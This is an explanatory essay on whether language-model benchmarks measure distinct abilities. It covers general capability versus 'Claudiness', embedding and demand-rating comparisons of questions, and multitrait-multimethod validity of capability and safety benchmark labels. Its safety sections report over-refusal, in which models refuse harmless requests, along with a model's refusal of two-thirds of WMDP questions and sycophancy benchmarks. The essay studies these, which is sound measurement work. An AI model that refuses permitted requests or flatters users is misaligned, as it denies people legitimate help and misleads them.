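Relatedness among models can also change which pattern appears. If the sample includes many models from one company, and they share an unusual mix of strengths, that mix may appear to be a relationship between abilities.

### General capability and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a 2025 post by Greg Burnham, describes what looks like such a pattern. Epoch AI had already found that its Capabilities Index matched scores on 39 benchmarks quite well. Burnham used principal component analysis to look for other patterns in the data. He included benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated each missing score from the five most similar models.

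The first component, a weighted sum of benchmark scores in which every weight is positive, captured about half the variance. Among the benchmarks that make up 80% of the total weight, the weights range only from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Science questions, coding, competition mathematics and games all contribute, so Burnham calls this component general capability.

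The second component was barely larger than expected from random data. Its largest positive weights are on tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps: The Agent Company (0.42), which simulates office work; OSUniverse (0.37) and OSWorld (0.35), which involve operating a computer; and an environment based on the factory-building game Factorio (0.33). The negative weights are on VideoMME (−0.35) and VPCT (−0.28), which test visual understanding, and on the hardest FrontierMath problems (−0.26).

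Burnham at first described the component as being good at agent tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague summarized it as "it's Claude". The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, from the June 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest are all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and several versions of GPT-4o.

This is suggestive, but the five versions of Claude are not independent evidence. How the analysis filled in missing scores could also have exaggerated the pattern, since the models most similar to one Claude model may well be other Claude models. The component describes models from 2024 and 2025, so it may not fit later versions of Claude.

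Burnham mainly asks why the first component is so large, and offers two possible answers. In what Burnham calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only improve that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Models still improve at all of them because customers want models to do many things and developers pay for all of that work.

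The equations at the start of this section fit both cases. Two companies could run separate projects on chemistry, coding and translation, without progress in one ever helping another. If one company spends twice as much on every project, its models will probably lead on all three benchmarks. The scores will show a strong general factor, but g will measure the companies' spending instead of any single ability inside the models.

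AI history includes examples of each. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, could only play Go. Early large language models, trained on ordinary web text, could do many language tasks that had previously needed specialised systems.

Burnham regards the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnham sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries. This is not decisive either, because training on specialised tasks might still improve performance elsewhere.

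The truth could easily lie between the two, as in Thomson's model, where each small ability helps with many tasks but not all.

### What could tell the explanations apart

More correlations of the same kind cannot show why benchmarks rank models the same way, because a single ability, many overlapping abilities and a company's broad spending can all produce the same correlations. Using more than one factor does not solve this problem either. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) describes benchmark scores with four abilities instead of one, and this predicts left-out scores better. But repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities. They gave the same four only after extra assumptions were added, such as that new releases usually improve on older ones in the same family.

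The data also include human test-takers. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles but close to chance on graduate-level science questions like those in GPQA. Many language models do the opposite. No single scale can rank both groups correctly on both tests. So even if two benchmarks rank language models alike, their tasks may not require the same ability, and the agreement may depend on how people have built language models so far.

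Burnham proposes finding an unusual benchmark that no model has trained on and checking whether its scores follow general capability. A close match would be evidence for the deep world, because developers could not have prepared for the test. But outsiders do not know what the training data contain, so they cannot be sure what counts as unusual. New benchmarks also attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, so the well-known ones may misrepresent how far abilities carry over.

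A more direct approach is to change one model and see which scores change. Suppose a developer gives a model extra training in chemistry and compares it with a copy that received the same amount of unrelated training. If a single ability underlies the scores and chemistry training improves it, translation should improve too, roughly in proportion to its loading on that ability. If the abilities are separate, only chemistry should improve. If they overlap as Thomson proposed, some benchmarks should improve more than others, depending on what each shares with the chemistry tasks. Using two copies of the same model avoids the problem of comparing companies with different budgets.

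## What does comparing the questions themselves reveal, and what does it miss?

The correlation between two benchmarks depends on which models researchers test. Comparing the questions avoids this dependence, so it is a separate way to find out whether two benchmarks overlap. A person can read two short benchmarks and compare them directly, but the 89 benchmarks that Wu and colleagues compared make 3,916 pairs, so software has to do most of the comparing.

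### Turning questions into numbers

The usual method turns each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and measures the angle between two vectors. For vectors a and b, the cosine of that angle is

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5), or 0.96.

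The simplest way to make such vectors is to count words, with one entry for each word. Here are two arithmetic problems with different stories:

- A baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls and sells 30. How many are left?
- A library buys 5 boxes of 20 books and lends 64. How many remain?

Both problems take a multiplication and then a subtraction, and the answers are 18 and 36. But they share only five words (a, of, and, how, many). The first has 15 different words and the second has 14, each used once, so the cosine is 5/√(15 × 14), or about 0.35.

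The next two problems have nearly identical wording:

- A coat costs $80 before a 20% discount. What is its price after the discount?
- A coat costs $80 after a 20% discount. What is its price before the discount?

The two questions contain exactly the same words, so their cosine is 1. But the first answer is 80 × 0.8, or $64, and the second is 80 ÷ 0.8, or $100. A model that always multiplies by 0.8 would get only the first right.

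Modern software uses an encoder, a neural network that produces vectors, called embeddings, meant to reflect what a text means. One popular encoder, Sentence Transformers' *all-mpnet-base-v2*, represents each text as 768 numbers. Its developers trained it on more than a billion pairs of related texts, such as duplicate questions, or the title and abstract of a scientific paper. Given one text, the encoder had to pick out its partner from a random set. This training teaches it to associate libraries with books and can teach it something about word order, but does much less to teach it that the baker problem and the library problem take the same steps.

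The encoder's results on BRIGHT, a test of finding texts whose relevance takes some reasoning to see, fit this. Sentence Transformers lists a score of 5.33 out of 100 for finding competition-mathematics problems that use the same technique as a given problem. The scores for finding passages that help answer questions are 15.1 in biology and 20.41 in earth science. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ in other ways, but the mathematics score is very low.

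### Comparing whole benchmarks

Wu and colleagues used embeddings to compare entire benchmarks. The main text of their paper describes four steps:

1. Draw equally large random samples of questions from the two benchmarks, each as large as the smaller benchmark.
2. Join the questions in each sample into one long text.
3. Embed both texts and calculate the cosine between them.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times with new samples and average the results.

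Most similarities fell between 0.1 and 0.4, whether or not the benchmarks belonged to the same category. Wu and colleagues conclude that embeddings capture superficial likeness between questions and reveal little about the abilities the questions test. The arithmetic problems suggest they are at least partly right. But flaws in the procedure could by themselves produce a narrow range of similarities.

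The detailed algorithm in the paper's appendix cuts each joined text to the encoder's maximum length. Wu and colleagues mention MPNet as an example of a suitable encoder but don't give a version. If they used the standard one, all-mpnet-base-v2, it processed only the first 384 word pieces (words or parts of words) of each text. Its settings also contain a limit of 512, but a maintainer confirmed in the discussion *max model size / max seq length* that 384 takes priority.

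Cutting the joined text at 384 word pieces leaves room for about six questions of 60 word pieces each. A single law question with a long scenario could take up most of that space. The cut also makes it pointless to draw equally large samples, because nearly every joined text would end up at that length anyway.

The appendix also departs from the main text by embedding the smaller benchmark only once and resampling only the larger one. Suppose the benchmarks have 250 and 1,000 questions, all 60 word pieces long, and each sample comes out in random order. Over 1,000 repetitions, the encoder would read all but two or three of the larger benchmark's questions at least once. It would read the same first six questions of the smaller benchmark every time and never the other 244. If the smaller benchmark's file is sorted by subject, those six might all be about algebra. The average would look stable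 only because the repetitions never change the smaller benchmark's embedding, which is the part of the comparison most likely to be wrong.

It is also hard to say whether 0.4 is a high or a low similarity. The algorithm assigns every benchmark a similarity of 1 with itself without calculating it. Splitting one benchmark into two random halves and comparing them would give a more useful reference point. If the halves had a similarity of only 0.4, two different benchmarks at 0.4 would be about as alike as this method can show.

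Embedding every question separately and finding its closest match in the other benchmark would work better. This would use all the questions and suit the encoder better, since the Sentence Transformers team intends it for sentences and short paragraphs. It would also show which questions match, so a person could check the pairs. But it would probably still rate the two coat problems as near-duplicates.

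### Do similar questions get similar results?

In the earlier study *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) compared individual questions within a benchmark, not across two. They asked whether models that succeed on one question also tend to succeed on others with a similar meaning.

For each question, they recorded how every model did. With five models, a record might be (1, 1, 0, 1, 0), where 1 is a right answer. They then calculated two similarities for each pair of questions, one between the records (s_perf) and one between embeddings of the texts (s_sem), using an OpenAI encoder called ada-2. For each question, they took all the pairs that included it and fitted

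s_perf = β s_sem + ε,

where ε is the error. A positive β means that the more alike two texts are, the more alike the models' results. To see what chance would produce, they repeated the analysis on 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

| Benchmark | Task | Questions | Models | Did similar texts get similar results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Judge whether a statement follows from a passage | 1,200 | 12 | Not for the questions, but yes for notes on why a model had failed |
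| HellaSwag | Choose the likeliest continuation of an event | 1,005 | 13 | No strong evidence |
| CommonsenseQA | Answer everyday multiple-choice questions | 1,221 | 14 | No strong evidence |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Summarise news stories | 1,150 | 8 | Yes |

The wording of the questions mattered only for CNN/Daily Mail. This benchmark is scored with ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, so a model does well if it picks out the right names and terms. Articles about the economy or global warming, for example, produced similar patterns of scores. For HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, Ailem and colleagues suspect that the encoder responded to similarities between the answer options, which have little to do with how a model reaches its answer.

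For ANLI, people wrote questions meant to fool a language model and explained why the model went wrong, for example that "the model might not know math". When two explanations were similar, current models' results on the two questions tended to be similar too. Ailem and colleagues conclude that common failure points, meaning kinds of reasoning that many models get wrong, matter more than a question's subject. As in the coat problems, a model that can't work backwards from a discounted price will fail any question that requires it, whether the question is about coats or cars.

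This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from a single benchmark. The written reasons are people's guesses about models from 2020 or earlier, not about the 12 models in the study. Ailem and colleagues also don't separate shared failure points from difficulty. Two hard questions will have similar records because most models fail both, even if they fail for unrelated reasons. If questions that require arithmetic are harder than the rest of ANLI, the explanations would predict the results just as well. Subtracting each question's average score before comparing the records would help separate the effect of shared failure points from that of difficulty.

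The study also shows that the mix of questions can change how a benchmark ranks models. When Ailem and colleagues gave some questions more weight than others, some models moved by as many as five places. Under random weights, the top two models on ANLI swapped places about half the time, but that would also happen if they were practically tied. On CNN/Daily Mail, there were almost no swaps. So two benchmarks could contain the same kinds of questions and still rank models differently because one has more arithmetic and the other has more vocabulary.

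### Rating what each question requires

Another approach is to rate how much of each ability a question requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system called ADeLe, which has 18 scales for this.

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Abilities (11) | Attention and search; understanding language; expressing ideas; forming concepts and abstractions; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; understanding other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
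| Knowledge (5) | Natural sciences; applied sciences; formal sciences, such as mathematics; social sciences and humanities; everyday knowledge |
| Other sources of difficulty (2) | How unusual the question is; how long a competent person would need |

Each scale runs from 0 (not needed) to 5 or more, with a description and three example questions for every level. In one classic puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the reader has to say where Sally will look for it. This question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate figure, unguessability, is the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four equally plausible options.

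OpenAI's model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. The ratings for a benchmark's questions make up its demand profile, which can be compared with another benchmark's profile even if the two benchmarks have no words in common.

The baker and library problems should get nearly the same ratings, which is an improvement on comparing their words. The coat problems would probably get similar ratings too, although working backwards might count as slightly harder. The scales measure how much quantitative reasoning a question needs, not which operations it takes. Someone would have to write out the solutions to distinguish the coat problems, but many questions can be solved in several ways.

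### How far can the ratings be trusted?

Zhou and colleagues first had five people rate a sample of questions to check whether their ratings agreed. Agreement, measured by r_WG, averaged 0.83 across the scales, with a low of 0.70. r_WG compares the spread of the ratings with the spread expected from random answers, and researchers usually regard 0.7 as good. The five then settled on joint ratings through structured discussion and revision.

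GPT-4o's agreement with these joint ratings averaged 0.86. Zhou and colleagues call this figure r_WG in one place and a Spearman correlation in another. The difference matters because a Spearman correlation would stay high even if GPT-4o rated every question one level too high. That error would have little effect on a comparison of two benchmarks, since both would shift by the same amount, but it would make the levels themselves unreliable.

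People and GPT-4o could agree on the ratings because they share a mistaken idea of what makes a question hard, so Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the ratings predict which questions a model gets right. They ran 15 models on all the questions and trained a simple statistical program to predict each model's successes from the 18 ratings and unguessability. They measured the program's accuracy by AUROC, the probability that it assigns a higher chance of success to a question the model gets right than to one the model gets wrong. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

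Predictions based on the ratings had an average AUROC of 0.84. A similar program using embeddings reached 0.81, and a language model that Zhou and colleagues trained to make the predictions matched the ratings at 0.84. On tasks left out of the training data, the ratings scored 0.81, compared with 0.74 for embeddings and 0.79 for the language model. When Zhou and colleagues left out whole benchmarks, the ratings fell to 0.75, and the other two methods declined much more sharply.

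This is good evidence that the ratings capture something that the wording alone does not. It is weaker evidence against embeddings in general, because the test averaged each question's word vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector. GPT-4o's own results were the easiest to predict from the ratings, but they were also the easiest to predict with the other two methods. The reason may therefore be something other than GPT-4o rating questions by how hard it found them itself.

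The predictions also don't validate each of the 18 scales individually. Zhou and colleagues found that six dimensions predicted success about as well as all 19. The scale for forming concepts and abstractions correlates above 0.8 with two others. Some of the scales may therefore measure much the same thing, at least on these questions, so a difference between two benchmarks on one of those scales deserves less confidence than the table of scales suggests.

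### Benchmarks that require more than their labels suggest

The ratings showed that the abilities some benchmarks require differ from those they are meant to test. The Civil Service Examination in the AGIEval collection is meant to test logical reasoning, but its questions also make considerable demands on nearly every other scale, apart from spatial reasoning and expressing ideas. Zhou and colleagues found much the same with the reasoning section of LiveBench, which is meant to test only logical and spatial reasoning.

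A benchmark can also cover too narrow a range of difficulty. TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA all test reasoning about time, but Zhou and colleagues found that their questions vary little in what they demand. Such a benchmark can't distinguish models that are all well above or all well below its level. This criticism is less certain than the one about the Civil Service Examination, since none of the 18 scales is specifically about time.

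These differences can have large effects on scores. According to *ADeLe*, Microsoft's account of the version of the research published in *Nature*, the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on a more demanding one. But tests that produce different scores may still rank models in the same order.

An extra demand also does not always affect the ranking, because all the models may meet it. The ratings describe what the questions require, while rankings depend on which of those requirements some models meet better than others.

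Combining the ratings with results from models can show where rankings should diverge. In Zhou and colleagues' data, scores on the knowledge scales depended mostly on model size, while models trained to reason step by step did better on logical and quantitative reasoning. A large ordinary model should therefore do relatively better on a benchmark that mainly requires knowledge, and a small reasoning model on one that mainly requires logic. If the same models led on both benchmarks, that would be a reason to doubt either the ratings or the idea that the two abilities are separate.

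### What the questions can settle

Comparing questions provides the strongest evidence when it shows what a benchmark doesn't measure. Most of the questions in ADeLe rate 0 for spatial reasoning and for understanding other minds. A benchmark made up entirely of such questions can't be a good test of either ability, even if its scores correlate closely with those of a benchmark that is. Comparing questions can also show overlap without relying on score correlations, as when half of one benchmark's questions appear in another with the names changed.

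Two benchmarks with different questions may still measure many of the same abilities. Under Thomson's theory, for example, chemistry and translation questions might draw on many of the same small abilities. An encoder or rating scale can't show whether they do in a particular model.

Similar questions don't prove that models use the same ability either. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring models' tendencies as well as their abilities, defines a question's demands as what a fully competent solver must have to answer correctly. Actual models may reach the correct answer in other ways. The small model that Chandak and colleagues trained on answer options alone did far better than chance, although it can't have met most of the demands a rater would list.

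Comparing the questions also doesn't show whether a model is answering from memory. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) study semantic duplicates, which are training texts equivalent to a test question but worded differently. A model that has seen many versions of the baker problem might answer the library problem by following a familiar pattern, while another model works it out. The two problems would have the same ratings and the same correct answer, but they would test recall in one model and arithmetic in the other.

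## Do benchmarks with the same label measure the same thing?

Benchmark makers usually label their benchmarks by what they want them to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. Testing a label requires evidence that scores correlate strongly with scores on other benchmarks of the same construct (convergent validity) and less strongly with scores on benchmarks of different constructs (discriminant validity). It also requires a way to separate the effect of the construct from the effect of a shared format.

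### Crossing constructs with formats

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a combination of a construct and a method of measuring it. Both affect the score. To separate these effects, a researcher measures at least two constructs, each by at least two methods, and correlates all the results.

Here is an invented matrix for two constructs (arithmetic and history) and two formats (multiple choice and written answers). The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which measure how closely a benchmark's scores agree when the benchmark is repeated.

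| | Arithmetic, multiple choice | History, multiple choice | Arithmetic, written | History, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| History, multiple choice | 0.45 | (0.90) | | |
| Arithmetic, written | 0.70 | 0.25 | (0.85) | |
| History, written | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.40 | (0.85) |

How high a correlation should be depends on what the two benchmarks have in common.

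| What they share | In the example | What it should be |
|---|---|---|
| Construct and format | 0.85 to 0.90 | Highest |
| Construct only | 0.65 and 0.70 | High |
| Format only | 0.40 and 0.45 | Lower |
| Neither | 0.25 | Lowest |

The two arithmetic benchmarks correlate at 0.70 despite their different formats, which is evidence of convergent validity. Both same-construct correlations are also higher than any correlation between arithmetic and history, which is evidence of discriminant validity. The 0.45 and 0.25 correlations are both between arithmetic and history, so the extra 0.20 in the first probably comes from both tests being multiple choice. Campbell and Fiske also want the pattern of correlations between constructs to be the same for every method, but checking that takes at least three constructs.

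Now suppose the two arithmetic benchmarks correlated at only 0.30, and the two multiple-choice benchmarks at 0.75. Someone who saw only the 0.75 might conclude that arithmetic and history require the same ability, when the scores mostly reflect skill at multiple-choice tests.

Campbell and Fiske found this second pattern in much of the psychology of their time. In data from 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test. The word-association test had a reliability of only 0.28, which would keep the correlation below about 0.48 but doesn't explain a value as low as 0.13.

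Researchers could vary more than format. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating rewordings, assigned personas and translations as methods too, though not for arithmetic or code.

### Sorting benchmarks by label

Desai and colleagues adapted the design to language models. They collected 17 capability benchmarks with four labels (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and 39 safety benchmarks with seven labels (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias). They tested 53 models from 31 families on at most 1,000 questions from each benchmark.

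They could not fill in a complete matrix, because benchmark makers don't vary construct and format systematically. Instead, they compared the average Spearman correlation over all pairs of benchmarks with the same label to the average over pairs with different labels. This avoids using any single benchmark, which might itself be bad, as the standard for the others.

They dropped eight benchmarks before the main analysis. On four of them, including the reading test BoolQ and the film-review test IMDB, the best model beat the median model by less than 5% of the possible score range, so these benchmarks can barely rank the stronger models.

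The other four seemed to measure whether models followed the answer format. One was bAbI, a set of short reasoning puzzles. The instructions required a one-word answer, but for 52 of the 1,000 questions the correct answer was a two-step route, such as "west north". A model that followed the instructions could not get these questions right, and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong.

Desai and colleagues found these faults by checking how three models ranked on HELM's version of the same benchmarks. They could check only 14 of the 56 benchmarks this way, so the others could have similar faults. With three models, a faulty benchmark would also produce the right order by chance one time in six.

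The labels are open to question. Desai and colleagues used HELM's categories where they existed and otherwise grouped benchmarks by how their makers described them. "Reasoning" therefore includes grade-school mathematics, law-school admission questions, guessing how an everyday event continues, and deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. "Unsafe behaviour" includes sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with the user) and WMDP (a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons). If benchmarks within such a group give conflicting results, the group may be too broad, even if each benchmark is sound.

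### Capability labels barely separate

Among capability benchmarks, excluding summarisation, the average correlation between two benchmarks was the same to two decimal places whether or not they shared a label. For example, model rankings on a reasoning benchmark matched those on a knowledge benchmark about as closely as those on another reasoning benchmark. Epoch AI found a small difference of about 0.1 using its own categories, but most of the agreement was still present between benchmarks in different categories.

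Summarisation did differ from the other groups, but the scoring method could explain this. The group contains only two benchmarks, both made from news articles, and they are the only two in the collection scored by ROUGE-2. This metric counts shared pairs of words, so a model that writes good summaries in its own words would do badly on both.

Labels seemed to matter more in an older sample. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 HELM tasks. One of the researchers, a cognitive scientist, had labelled each task with the main ability it tests. Correlations were generally strongest between tasks with the same label, and three factors, which the researchers called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, explained 82% of the variance.

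But the four tasks that define the language-modelling factor also share a method. They measure how well a model predicts text, or which of two sentences it assigns a higher probability, rather than how well it answers questions. The sample of models was also small for an analysis of 27 tasks, and Burnell and colleagues describe the fit of their statistical model as somewhat poor. So it is hard to tell whether abilities have become less distinct since 2023 or only looked distinct then.

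Desai and colleagues did not remove general ability from the scores before comparing them, though they recommend doing so in future work. If general ability accounts for most of the variance in every capability benchmark, a smaller ability that only reasoning benchmarks share could be hard to see in the averages. The result means that ranking models by these scores doesn't distinguish reasoning from knowledge, but models may still have a separate reasoning ability.

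### One latent trait or two?

Two benchmarks can rank models alike overall even if different models succeed on different questions. Desai and colleagues therefore ran a second test on the answers to individual questions, using the 37 benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong.

The test uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model a number θ for its level on a latent trait, meaning an ability or tendency that nobody can observe directly, and gives each question a difficulty b. The probability that the model answers correctly is

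P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

The probability is 50% when θ equals b, about 73% when θ is one unit higher than b, and about 27% when θ is one unit lower.

For each pair of benchmarks, the test goes as follows:

1. Cut the larger benchmark down to the size of the smaller one and pool the answers.
2. Hide a random 20% of the answers.
3. Fit the formula to the rest in two ways, once with a single θ per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate θ for each benchmark.
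4. Predict the hidden answers both ways, and measure accuracy by AUC (the same measure as AUROC).
5. Subtract the single-trait AUC from the separate-trait AUC. Repeat with ten different random splits and average the results.

A difference near zero means that one number per model predicts the answers to both benchmarks about as well as two numbers do. A larger difference means that models have different levels on the two benchmarks.

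| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Knowledge with knowledge | 0.002 |
| Over-refusal with over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Reasoning with knowledge | 0.011 |
| Two capability benchmarks with the same label | 0.012 |
| Reasoning with reasoning | 0.016 |
| Refusal with refusal | 0.021 |
| Two safety benchmarks with the same label | 0.032 |
| Refusal with over-refusal | 0.062 |

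Two reasoning benchmarks need separate traits slightly more than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do (0.016 against 0.011). If "reasoning" named a single ability, two reasoning benchmarks should need separate traits less. Desai and colleagues conclude that "reasoning" and "knowledge" don't refer to distinguishable abilities.

That seems right for the reasoning benchmarks, but not for the knowledge benchmarks. A single trait describes a pair of knowledge benchmarks almost perfectly (0.002), but describes a knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark less well (0.011). So the knowledge benchmarks may share a fairly coherent trait, while the reasoning benchmarks may have less in common. This would fit the range of tasks labeled as reasoning.

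All of these gains are small, partly because both versions of the formula already account for the difficulty of the questions. Almost every model gets the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, so difficulty alone predicts many of the results.

The published confidence intervals are narrow (0.010 to 0.011 for reasoning with knowledge), but they come from resampling the questions, not the models. They show that other questions of the same kind would give a similar result for these 53 models. It is unknown how much the result would change with a different set of models.

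The two analyses sometimes disagree. CALM, a bias benchmark, correlates at 0.57 with the database-matching benchmark, but the gain from separate traits is 0.063, as large as the gain for refusal and over-refusal. A correlation of 0.57 leaves about two-thirds of the variance unshared, and a second trait could explain some of it. The analyses may also use different scores. CALM's overall score measures how unevenly a model treats demographic groups, whereas the test on individual questions requires answers marked right or wrong.

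### Why safety benchmarks with the same label disagree

Scores on safety benchmarks with the same label correlated less with each other than scores on capability benchmarks did, by 0.29 on average. Correlations near or below zero were common within the refusal, safety detection and bias labels. The gap was wider among models released from October 2024 onwards (0.38) than among older ones (0.21), so older models alone don't explain it.

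When two measures of one construct disagree, Campbell and Fiske suggest considering that neither measure works, that one measures something else, or that the construct is not a single thing. The last is a serious possibility for safety. Desai and colleagues compare safety to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up scores for five signs that need not be correlated, and nobody considers it a bad measure for that reason. Similarly, a model could avoid stereotypes when it answers questions about a passage but still recommend loans unequally. Stereotyping and unequal recommendations are both forms of bias, but a developer could fix one without affecting the other.

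Scoring rules can also make a single score depend on both knowledge and refusals. Desai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong on questions with an objectively correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions, so its score is a poor measure of how much dangerous knowledge it has. A model that has a lot of this knowledge but often refuses could get the same score as one that has little.

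### Refusal and over-refusal

The clearest separation in the data is between refusal and over-refusal benchmarks, which tend to rank models in opposite orders. Over-refusal benchmarks test whether a model answers harmless requests, such as a shop owner asking which shoplifting methods to look out for. Scores on the two kinds correlate at −0.42 on average, and at −0.48 when a different language model grades some of the answers.

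Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, had reported a stronger relationship across 32 models. Models that rejected more toxic requests also rejected more safe ones, with a Spearman correlation of 0.89. The correlation is positive because Cui and colleagues counted rejections in both cases, while Desai and colleagues scored each benchmark by whether the model did the right thing. It may be stronger partly because the same process of generating and rewriting prompts produced both sets of requests.

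Both correlations are consistent with a single tendency towards caution. In the test on individual questions, refusal and over-refusal had the largest gain from separate traits of any pair of labels (0.062). This seems to count against a single tendency, but the single-trait formula assumes that a higher θ helps on every question.

Suppose a cautious model has a level of 1 on refusal and −1 on over-refusal, and a permissive model has the reverse. With separate traits, the formula predicts that the cautious model will succeed on 73% of average refusal questions and 27% of average over-refusal questions. With one trait, the best-fitting θ is about 0 for both models, which predicts 50% on both kinds of question. Two traits would then fit better than one, even though caution alone explains both models.

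Desai and colleagues knew of this limitation and reversed the scores of the privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks before comparing them with capability benchmarks, because those correlations were strongly negative. Their description of this step doesn't mention over-refusal. If they didn't reverse the over-refusal scores, the 0.062 shows that a refusal score can't replace an over-refusal score, but the two could still reflect the same tendency. Reversing the over-refusal scores and repeating the test would help settle this. A second trait would probably still be needed to explain the scores fully, since −0.42 is far from a perfect inverse relationship.

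### Safety benchmarks that follow capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure safety. The paper gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, the first principal component of the model's results on 12 benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K, and then correlated this score with results on safety benchmarks.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability score |
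|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. For comparison, the average correlation between capability benchmarks was 0.68. Ren and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", where developers present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. They also mention the jangle fallacy, which is assuming that two things differ because they have different names.

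A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with general capability can still measure what its name says. A model that knows more about everything will also know more about ethics, so ETHICS could be a good test of moral knowledge. But the correlation undermines the use of a higher ETHICS score as evidence that a developer has done something for safety beyond making the model better in general. A higher score also doesn't show whether the model behaves well. Ren and colleagues point out that scores on the tests of knowledge rose with capability while scores on the tests of behaviour did not, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring each benchmark.

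Desai and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly, in absolute value, with capability benchmarks than with other kinds of safety benchmarks. The average difference was only 0.04, too small to conclude much from about any one of them.

### Effects of format and scoring

In Desai and colleagues' data, the bias benchmarks come closest to a full Campbell and Fiske matrix because several have separate scores for gender and race. If gender bias were a coherent construct, gender scores from different benchmarks should resemble each other. But the average correlation between gender and race scores from the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than the average between scores for the same group from different benchmarks. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the scores for the same group must have correlated at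 0.28 or less on average.

This is the same result as in 1934, with benchmarks in place of classmates' ratings. But the benchmarks differ in more than method. In one, the model answers questions about a short passage, and in another, it guesses a person's income. They may capture different kinds of unfairness, each of which affects women and racial minorities in a similar way.

Ren and colleagues report a cleaner case, in which only the scoring rule changes. They compared two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Across chat models answering MMLU questions, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while the root-mean-square calibration error correlated with it at only 0.20.

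The difference arises because the Brier score is the squared calibration error plus a second term, p(1 − p) averaged over the questions, where p is the chance of being right at a given level of confidence. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time has zero calibration error, and so does one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. But the second term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second. Lower is better, so the more accurate model gets the better Brier score even though both are perfectly calibrated.

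Desai and colleagues also tried to compare the effects of format and label directly. They sorted all the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks into three formats: multiple choice, free answers that a program matches against a stored answer, and free answers that a language model grades (an LLM judge). They used a partial Mantel test, a form of regression for data about pairs, to predict the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from whether they shared a label and whether they shared a format.

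| How they coded format | Coefficient for shared format | Coefficient for shared label |
|---|---|---|
| Three formats | 0.275 | 0.138 |
| LLM judge or anything else | 0.526 | −0.058 |

When Desai and colleagues coded three formats, both label and format mattered, but format mattered about twice as much. When they coded only whether an LLM judge graded the answers, the effect of the label disappeared. The quirks of one judge don't seem to be responsible, because they regraded four benchmarks with a different judge and got almost the same result.

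The second row is less informative than it looks, because format and label overlap almost completely. An LLM judge grades nine of the ten refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks. Grouping benchmarks by whether they use a judge therefore separates nearly all the refusal benchmarks from the rest. The reasoning and comprehension benchmarks would agree with one another anyway, as capability benchmarks generally do, but this agreement appears in the regression as an effect of format.

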